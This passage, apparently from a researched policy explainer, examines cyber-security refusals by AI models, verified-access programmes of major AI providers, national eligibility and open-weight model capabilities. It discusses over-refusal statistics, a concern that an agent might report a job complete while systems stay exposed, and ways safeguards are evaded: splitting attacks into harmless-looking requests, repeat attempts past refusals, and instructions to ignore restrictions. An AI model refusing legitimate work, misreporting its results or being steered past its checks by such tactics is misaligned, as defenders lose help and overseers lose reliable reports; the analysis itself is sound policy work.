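Some of the refusals were arguably reasonable. One student, who wanted to train a competition team, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web app on a network every five seconds. Anthropic now classifies this kind of password attack as high-risk. The student had a legitimate purpose, but a provider could not have confirmed it, and the program would work equally well on somebody else's network.

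### Claims of authority in security and in court

To test whether claims of authority cause refusals, Campbell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the same prompts without phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Llama answered the request for the password program after the rewrite changed "competition try-out" to "challenge".

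This is better evidence than the unpaired comparison, but some of the drop may be due to chance. The researchers describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused, and a model may answer a refused prompt on the second attempt even with the same wording. Resending the original prompts would have shown how often that happens.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, October 2026) found the same pattern in legal work, using a stronger design. The researchers sent 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, each with and without an introduction such as "I am a defense lawyer" or one presenting the user as legal counsel at a national supreme court. They tested four small open-weight models on their own computer, so no provider's filter could have affected the results.

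Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B refused 2 to 20 times as often with the legal introductions as without them. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim to be a lawyer or court official than after an explicit instruction to ignore their restrictions. The legal introductions made no clear difference to Qwen3 8B, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction.

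Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. The supreme court introduction raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing. The same claim can evidently help or hinder a user to different degrees in different languages, even with the same model.

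Small models may not behave like the large hosted ones, and neither study can show why the effect occurs. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authority marks a request as sensitive, or that models learn to distrust such claims because attackers use them in jailbreaks. If the second explanation is right, the distrust is partly sensible. Anyone can claim authority, so the claim is weak evidence of permission, but it isn't evidence of bad intent either. Ideally, it would have little effect on whether the model refuses.

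Describing their job may therefore not help defenders who are refused. It might correct a mistaken assumption about their nationality, but it might also make the request look more suspicious. A plain technical question may work better.

### Refusals add up when an agent does the work

A person who gets a refusal can reword the request or do the step by hand, but an agent may be unable to do either. If a model refuses 12.2% of requests, the chance that it accepts five independent requests in a row is 0.878⁵, or about 52%. For ten requests, it is about 27%.

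Refusals would stop some jobs more often. For example, an agent might investigate an intrusion, analyse the malware it finds and then harden the server. At the competition's refusal rates for those three tasks, its chance of getting through all of them without a refusal is 0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562, or about 30%.

These figures assume that each refusal is independent of the others, which is unlikely. Refusals tend to cluster, since every step of a conversation about ransomware is risky, while no step of one about log files is. Clustering leaves more jobs with no refusals. In the extreme case, where a model refuses either every step of a job or none, 87.8% of jobs would have no refusals. At the competition's overall refusal rate, the share of five-step jobs with no refusals would therefore probably be between 52% and 88%.

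The consequences of a refusal matter as much as the refusal rate. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent could report a job as complete when the system is still exposed. A fallback model lowers that risk if the developer has set one up. Developers commonly tell an agent in its standing instructions that it is authorised to do security work. If claims of authority do raise refusals, that instruction could make them more likely at every step.

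### Could a filter judge the content of a request instead?

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose that providers ignore the user's stated purpose and judge what the answer would do. They rate a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could cause
- how much expertise the answer would supply
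- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A provider would then write rules based on these ratings. For example, asking a model to scan a company's code for common flaws makes a minimal contribution to an attack. Asking it to also write an exploit for each flaw makes a meaningful contribution, and asking it to then find targets on the internet and attack them gets the highest rating. A provider could allow the scan for everyone and refuse the other two requests.

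The ratings can separate requests that look almost the same. Standard lists of hacking techniques group making a program start automatically on a Windows computer with doing the same on a Cisco network device. Irregular's experts rated the Windows request as much more common among legitimate users and less risky, partly because antivirus software would probably notice any abuse.

This method would remove the effect of claims like "I'm on the blue team" and also make some attacks harder. The experts judged that fulfilling the request to copy password files and delete the logs would carry out core steps of an attack and bring defenders little benefit. Under a cautious policy, the model would refuse this request regardless of how the user introduced it.

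But ignoring stated purpose completely goes too far, because a user who announces a plan to rob a company has given good evidence of bad intent, even though another user's silence proves nothing. A provider could count an admission of bad intent as a reason to refuse while still giving no weight to assurances of good intent.

The proposal also has practical problems. Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests by hand and did not build an automated system. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example on whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes one to three years of experience or more than three. Their ratings of how common a request is were highly subjective because each expert knew different workplaces.

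Refusals also depend on which rules a provider chooses. Under the strictest of the three sample policies, a model would refuse to review an organisation's settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, because the experts rated the potential harm as medium. Linder and colleagues concede that this policy is too restrictive. Their method shows a provider the trade-off it is making, but not how many false alarms are acceptable.

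Attackers could also split a job into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where small steps added up to a serious attack. Their method rates each request separately, without reference to the user's history. OpenAI has tried to deal with this in Astra by making its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations and by expanding its monitoring of high-risk users.

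Any policy that refuses exploits to criminals based on content will also refuse them to authorised testers, so even a perfect rating of content would leave many defenders without help. Only information about the user can distinguish the two groups, which is why providers check the identity and work of people who want looser safeguards.

### Where the user's country comes in

Neither Anthropic's four classes nor OpenAI's description of its safeguards mentions any country. If an analyst in Nairobi and one in Boston both ask Fable to write an exploit, the same filter should apply with the same margin. The main difference between the analysts is likely to be which models they can access.

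Cyber refusals could also vary by language, but Campbell and colleagues did not compare languages, and the studies that did mostly used requests on other subjects. Translating the competition prompts and sending them to a current model would help test this.

A user's country could also affect refusals indirectly if it influences which accounts OpenAI treats as higher risk. OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its safety documents what makes an account higher risk. If using a VPN does, a defender who needs one to get around local censorship could receive more refusals.

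## Which defenders can have the safeguards relaxed, and does their country matter?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a verified access programme, which relaxes cyber safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked. A hospital analyst whose malware questions keep getting blocked could apply. The applicant's country matters, since applicants need an account and so have to be in a supported country. Anthropic and OpenAI publish no list of eligible countries or nationalities for these programmes, but OpenAI excludes some regions without naming them. Anthropic reviews applications for its least restricted tier with the US government.

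### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic merged two older schemes into its current Cyber Verification Program on October 6, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), one was Project Glasswing, which let organisations that secure critical software use Mythos. The other gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. The table shows the merged programme's tiers as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described them in early December.

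| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
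| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| US government takes part in the review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. None of them allows denial-of-service attacks, extortion or the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked during permitted work.

Defense Access is fairly easy to apply for. An individual must have a paid plan, describe their security work and complete Anthropic's usual identity check. An organisation must also confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the passwords its software uses) at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require a login method that a fake website can't capture, and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

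One person's experience suggests that verification can be quick. In September, a filter interrupted Van de Meer, who writes a German technology blog, during a Claude Code session. Van de Meer went through verification the same day (*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). That was under the old programme, which had a single tier and didn't include Mythos.

Red Team Access requires much more. The organisation must carry out background checks, control the devices its testers use and limit their outgoing network connections. It also has to prove that it really does this work, and the proof depends on the kind of applicant:

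- **A company's own red team** (staff who attack its systems to test them) needs evidence of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. It also needs evidence of the team's skill, and confirmation that someone in charge of the systems approves each test beforehand.
- **A testing firm** needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue.
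- **A smaller firm without such a proof** must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly and employ at least two certified testers. It also has to supply a recent contract, test report or client reference.
- **A government red team** names its lead, gives its approximate size, and shows its skill and authorisation much as a company team does.

Suppose two testers run a small firm in Nairobi. If both hold certificates such as the OSCP, which is earned by passing a practical hacking exam, they can apply through the small-firm route. If only one does, the firm also needs a CVE credit or an accreditation. This approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so the testers must apply again before using Claude for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on the second application in about a week, which makes about three weeks in total if both decisions arrive on time.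 A freelancer who applies as an individual can't get Red Team Access.

To get Specialized Access, an organisation must also explain what it can't do in the Red Team tier. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. But a Spanish power company that wanted to stage a high-risk attack on its own grid controls would probably need Specialized Access, and the US government would help review its application.

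### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in April the company began expanding it from a limited group to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Applicants now request access under the name Daybreak.

Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and is open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

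Blue doesn't relax the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI reduces refusals on those models only for Red users. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, an older model, but usually not from the newest ones. The same researcher could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. They must set up the key before they can start the identity check.

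Persona, the firm that also handles Anthropic's identity checks, runs a business check on organisations. OpenAI then makes its own "eligibility and suitability checks", which its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* doesn't describe further. Organisations in the Red tier must use single sign-on, where the employer controls every login. By default, they can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses registered in advance.

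Neither tier lets customers pass their access on to their own clients. A security company that wants to build a product on these models must use a separate partner programme.

OpenAI has separate terms for government users. The first question in its *Request Daybreak Access* is whether the applicant is a government entity or works on behalf of one. The terms appear in English in the Telugu edition of the application form, which uses the programme's original name. They limit government access to defensive work for an approved government mission or for infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. They forbid offensive operations, such as a spy agency breaking into a foreign network. Contractors may use the access only for the approved government work, not for their general corporate security.

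The terms don't name the governments that can qualify. OpenAI's April plan for government access promised to include governments "at every level", but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* noted that the plan referred to the "US and its allies" and didn't specify any government.

### Google's Fairwind

Google announced its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, on September 2, 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced it as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners.

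Google has used Fairwind to give defenders early access to its models. On October 1, it offered Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). On October 29, it released Gemini 4 Carbon, also limited to vetted defenders at first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Twelve days later, it opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

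Google has offered early access to a group of defenders in at least one foreign country. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools in wider* reported that Google would give Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators a version of Carbon with enhanced cyber abilities, along with CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code.

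### What the rules say about country and nationality

Anthropic's programme page lists no rule on country or nationality. The company's identity check accepts documents from most countries, but Anthropic doesn't name the exceptions. A Kenyan passport or a Canadian driving licence, for example, should work. Applicants still need a Claude account, so Anthropic's ordinary limits on location and ownership apply first.

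In October, Anthropic was more open about how it chose which organisations got access. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including its legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

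The legal environment and the risk of compulsion depend heavily on the country, and concern about compulsion also underlies Anthropic's ownership rule. Under these criteria, Anthropic could reject a firm in a supported country because of that country's laws. By December the list of reasons was no longer on the page. Anthropic may have dropped the criteria, or it may still use them privately, which would make it harder for a rejected applicant abroad to work out why.

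OpenAI tells users who find Daybreak unavailable that the programme "isn’t available in every region" and may expand, but it doesn't name the regions. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or give details about the checks.

An applicant who fails identity verification may not learn why. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user from South Korea described many failed attempts to photograph a national ID card. After that, the user couldn't start a new check to try a passport instead. South Korea is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, and the most likely cause of the block is the repeated failed attempts rather than nationality. But the user couldn't confirm this because support wouldn't share the criteria.

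An older OpenAI check had a clearer rule about countries. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that wanted its advanced models for an ID from a country its API supports. OpenAI's Daybreak pages don't repeat this rule, but they forbid using the programme to help sanctioned entities, which restricts whom a defender may work for rather than where the defender comes from.

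A hospital in Addis Ababa can't join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, however good its security team is, because Ethiopia isn't on Anthropic's list of supported countries. It could apply for OpenAI's Daybreak, since OpenAI's API supports Ethiopia, but it can't tell beforehand from OpenAI's help pages whether Ethiopia is one of the excluded regions.

### How access to Mythos spread beyond the United States

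The history of Mythos gives a better idea of how country has mattered in practice.

| Date in 2026 | Change in who could use Mythos | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 partners, mostly US companies, get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, start to join | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| June 12 | Order suspends Mythos 5, but some early testers keep Mythos Preview | US Commerce Department |
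| June 26 | Approved US organisations get Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department |
| August 21 | Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code | Anthropic |
| October 6 | Verified defenders can apply for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access |
| November 30 | Verified US public-sector teams get Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud | Anthropic |

Project Glasswing began as a largely American group. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) named Amazon, Google and Nvidia among the first partners. Tech Jack Solutions also listed the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

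The June expansion brought in many foreign organisations, but Anthropic didn't name them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, listed 15 countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia, though the list may be incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, added NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Tech Jack Solutions added Samsung.

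Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing this way is a sensible means of protecting the most people with the fewest licences, but it makes it hard for an organisation that serves one small country to be chosen. An attack on a national water company in Uruguay, for example, could never affect that many people. Such a country might still benefit indirectly, since most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own.

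The company also acknowledged that 200 organisations were far too few. It expected "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

The US order on foreign nationals took effect ten days after the expansion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, less than three weeks after the press reported that it had been given access.

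US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Access expanded slowly abroad after that. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum, described Mythos 5.1 as open only to some verified US organisations until the October changes.

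Since October, a security team in Germany or Japan has been able to apply for direct use of Mythos on the same published terms as one in Texas. In June, the US government still had to approve each customer. A team that applies for Defense Access should get an answer in two days. But Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the current models, so the organisations Anthropic picked in the spring keep an advantage over later applicants.

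Some access is still reserved for Americans. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on data covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology. A US agency that passes verification can now use the model on some of its most sensitive systems.

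### Is checking the user better than judging the request?

The main argument for verification is that a prompt can't prove who the user is. Anyone can type "I'm a penetration tester", but it is much harder to produce a registered company, two certified employees and a recent client reference.

In the invented example of 1,000 security requests, the stricter filter blocked 147 of 980 requests from defenders and 19 of 20 from attackers. Suppose the provider stops filtering verified users, who send 700 of the defenders' requests and, because of one vetting mistake, one of the attackers' requests. The filter would then block about 42 of the remaining 280 requests from defenders (15%) and 18 of the remaining 19 from attackers. False alarms would fall by more than two thirds, but one more attack request would get through.

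Unverified defenders would get all 42 of those false alarms, and their rate of false alarms would be no lower than before. If most of them worked in countries where verification is unavailable or difficult, the programme would make the system as a whole treat countries differently, even though the filter treats them alike. The provider might also feel less pressure to improve the filter once its largest customers no longer had to put up with its false alarms.

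Verification can't prove good intent either. A tester with a perfect record can attack a former employer, and a criminal can steal an approved account. The risk of theft is the best justification for the strict rules on logins, devices and the number of seats, since a stolen account with Red Team Access would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

**Large and accredited organisations** can qualify more easily, especially for the higher tiers. A bank probably already has a security certificate, controlled devices and background checks, while a three-person firm would have to set them up. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known security company can show more easily than a school's only IT technician.

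This objection applied strongly to Glasswing but is weaker now. Individuals can join Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, and many smaller organisations need nothing more. The companies also offer help that doesn't require a large budget. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidised access. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free security scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

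The required proofs are probably harder to get in poorer countries, though no study appears to have measured this. Exam fees and security keys cost more relative to local wages. Two of the accreditations Anthropic names, CHECK and FedRAMP, belong to British and American government schemes. An infrastructure operator that applies with its own red team also needs a listing in its sector's registry, which some countries may not have. But a researcher anywhere can earn a CVE credit by finding a flaw, and a testing firm with one recent credit in its name needs no certificates.

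**Data retention** is a more serious problem for some defenders. Anthropic requires it by default so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the arrangement as closer surveillance of specialists' activities in exchange for models without their filters. A team that uses Claude to find flaws in its own network leaves a record of those flaws with a company under US jurisdiction. A foreign government could reasonably refuse to leave such a record, even if Anthropic were willing to relax the safeguards for it.

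There are some ways around this. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal use. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but this wasn't generally available in early December. OpenAI doesn't include an exemption with Daybreak either, but organisations can request one separately.

**Control by a company or a foreign state** is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI has argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that access should depend on verification and accountability. But OpenAI still decides what counts as verification, which regions it covers and who passes. It once removed some individual Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise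 to restore their access.

Anthropic likewise reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A European grid operator applying for Specialized Access also depends on a review by a government that it can't vote for or sue in its own courts. That government may have good information about who is trustworthy, and it has a legitimate interest in keeping attack tools away from its enemies. But it could also favour its own companies or use access as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and the applicant might never know.

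Unless everyone gets an unfiltered Mythos, someone has to decide which defenders do. Those decisions could be fairer if providers published the regions they exclude, gave reasons for each rejection and let someone outside the company hear appeals. Giving reasons might help a few attackers improve their applications, but they would learn very little from a list of excluded regions.

Anthropic also shares some of the benefit without approving each defender individually. It argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, and can't give the model instructions. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), any Claude Enterprise customer has been able to run Mythos scans on its own code through Claude Security since August. A software company in Singapore can use this service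 without proving that it employs certified hackers, but a tester who needs a working exploit still has to apply for Red Team Access.

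## What do the limits cost defenders, and do they hold back attackers?

The June 2026 order is the best evidence of what defenders lose when they lose access to a model, because so many of them lost the same two models on the same night. It interrupted experiments at companies and security exercises at a US spy agency. But nobody appears to have measured the harm, for instance by counting flaws that went unfixed for longer, and nobody has publicly linked a break-in to the loss of the models.

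### Who lost access in June 2026

The order targeted foreigners, but it also affected the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect US government networks. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

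Those teams had been testing internal networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, had said that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised exercise.

The NSA may have kept older versions of the model under earlier arrangements. About 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), but it isn't publicly known whether the NSA was one of them. The licence requirement ended four days later, so the interruption probably lasted two to three weeks.

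*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, which helps protect US civilian networks, received the older Mythos Preview only days before the order and still had it on June 17. Cisco and Dragos also kept the Preview. For a few weeks, defenders with the older version were better off than those who had moved to the new one.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably had no working access to the model before the order, though several news outlets, including the German site heise, reported that it lost access because of the order. An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency wasn't yet using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree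 on terms and on a secure way to connect.

The order therefore hindered a promised evaluation, but it didn't stop one in progress. On September 10 an EU spokesman announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 90 days after the order, which was in force for only 18 of them, so most of the delay must have had other causes, such as the negotiations over terms or Anthropic's slow expansion abroad.

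Private companies lost time for experiments. Many had been using Mythos to look for flaws and try new ways of working, according to Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Gloster also expected trouble for security teams with foreign staff and warned that a blunt restriction could push people into workarounds that are harder to see. She made these predictions four days after the order.

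Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla used the older Preview to identify 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. These numbers aren't a fair comparison of the models, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But if even part of the difference came from the model, a team that had to go back to Opus for 18 days would have found noticeably fewer flaws.

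### The security experts' appeal

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals published a letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos. Within two more days, more than 100 people had signed. The signatories asked the government to lift the ban and adopt an open, scientific process for judging AI risks, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026).

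Two of their arguments are in tension. They wrote that the order took the best capabilities away from defenders, but also that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and the Chinese model Kimi could identify insecure code just as well. If so, defenders could have switched to those models and lost little.

Both arguments can be right if they concern different tasks. Many models could find the simple flaws in the Amazon report, which the signatories thought was the reason for the order. According to Stokel-Walker, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that Mythos combined several minor bugs and wrote code to test whether they were exploitable. Fewer models could do that. The letter is therefore a strong objection to the government's apparent reason for the order, but weaker evidence that the models posed no special risk.

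Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg that restricting Mythos wasn't necessarily right yet, though models might someday be able to do serious harm. Kamdjou stressed that understanding a flaw is still far from carrying out a successful attack.

The government lifted the controls 16 days after the letter, but the appeal's influence on that decision is unknown.

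### One request from four defenders

Suppose four defenders each want a model to confirm that a known flaw in their own server can be exploited. Three would probably be blocked on an ordinary Fable account, because Anthropic classes writing an exploit for one's own server as high-risk. The fourth couldn't open an account. The table shows what they could probably get by applying for verified access under the December 2026 rules.

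| Defender | Anthropic | OpenAI | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank's test team | A working exploit, with Red Team Access | A working exploit, with Daybreak Red | Proof of the team's skill and security controls |
| EU public agency | A working exploit, with Red Team Access | Probably the same, on government terms | Proof of authorisation, and which governments OpenAI accepts |
| Independent researcher in Kenya | A check of the flaw, but probably no working exploit | The same from an older model, if Kenya is covered | Both companies reserve the higher tier for organisations |
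| Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | No access | An ordinary account and a probable refusal | Anthropic's ownership rule, and OpenAI's undisclosed suitability checks |

**The bank** has the easiest case. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a new model that fits the bank's request almost exactly, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws within the scope researchers set. But a colleague in the bank's Hong Kong office couldn't send the same request to either company, because neither supports Hong Kong.

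Anthropic's Defense Access could be enough if the EU agency only wants to know whether the flaw is real. If the server controls a power grid, the agency would probably need the higher tier, Specialized Access, which includes a US government review.

**The Kenyan researcher** is limited by working alone, not by nationality. Anthropic would treat a lone researcher in Texas the same way. The Kenyan researcher could register a company, but it would have to meet Anthropic's requirements for testing firms.

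**The Singapore firm** is the only one whose owner's country determines the outcome. OpenAI sells to companies like it, but its standard safeguards would probably stop this request, and the firm can't know in advance whether it would pass the checks for Daybreak. It could still download a Chinese open-weight model and probably get an answer the same day.

### Do limits on defenders favour attackers?

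Criminals can use the Singapore firm's workaround too, which is the main argument against the limits. A hospital's tester who follows the rules may wait two weeks for approval, while a criminal who wants an exploit for the same flaw can download a model and run it privately without approval. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the June controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their systems.

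Tests of open-weight models support the claim that attackers have permissive tools. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but that a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

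Supporters of the limits reply that a permissive model isn't much use to an attacker if it isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In July, the British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

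In the first, models had to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any command. Kimi K3 never produced one, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models.

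One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, each failure that set off an alarm would give the security team a chance to notice the attack.

The researchers switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the results show how much capability the safeguards block, if they work. That capability has probably grown since July, given the Astra models' later success on the AI Security Institute's hardest network.

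The answer also depends on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, its newer model, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws in source code (84.5% against 83.8%). On the exploit test, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai has an interest in good scores, but its exploit-test figures for two older models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, closely match those of the two government institutes.

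On this evidence, stopping defenders from searching for flaws has little benefit, because attackers can already search about as well with a downloaded model. Limits on writing exploits and attacking whole networks still withhold some capability from attackers, but professional testers most need help with those same tasks.

### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

The limits withhold capabilities only for a while, because open-weight models later catch up with closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the more recent GLM-5.3 matches closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Barry used a different method, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened again.

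GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

AISI calls the gap "preparation time", in which defenders with the best models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities. This is the strongest argument for limits that give defenders access first, and also an argument against limits that keep them out. The 18 days of the June order would use up about 8% to 15% of a head start of 4 to 7 months. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after its release, when about 40% to 75% of that head start had passed.

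Open-weight developers could lengthen the head start by holding back their weights, but so far they have done this only briefly. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Users can remove many such safeguards after downloading a model.

There is some early evidence of what happens after a release. About a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software, including the coding platform GitLab, followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted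 to being nervous about it.

The wave of disclosures doesn't settle the question, because a rise can mean that defenders are making good use of AI to find and fix flaws. Lambert also describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, but the model had done the hard technical part.

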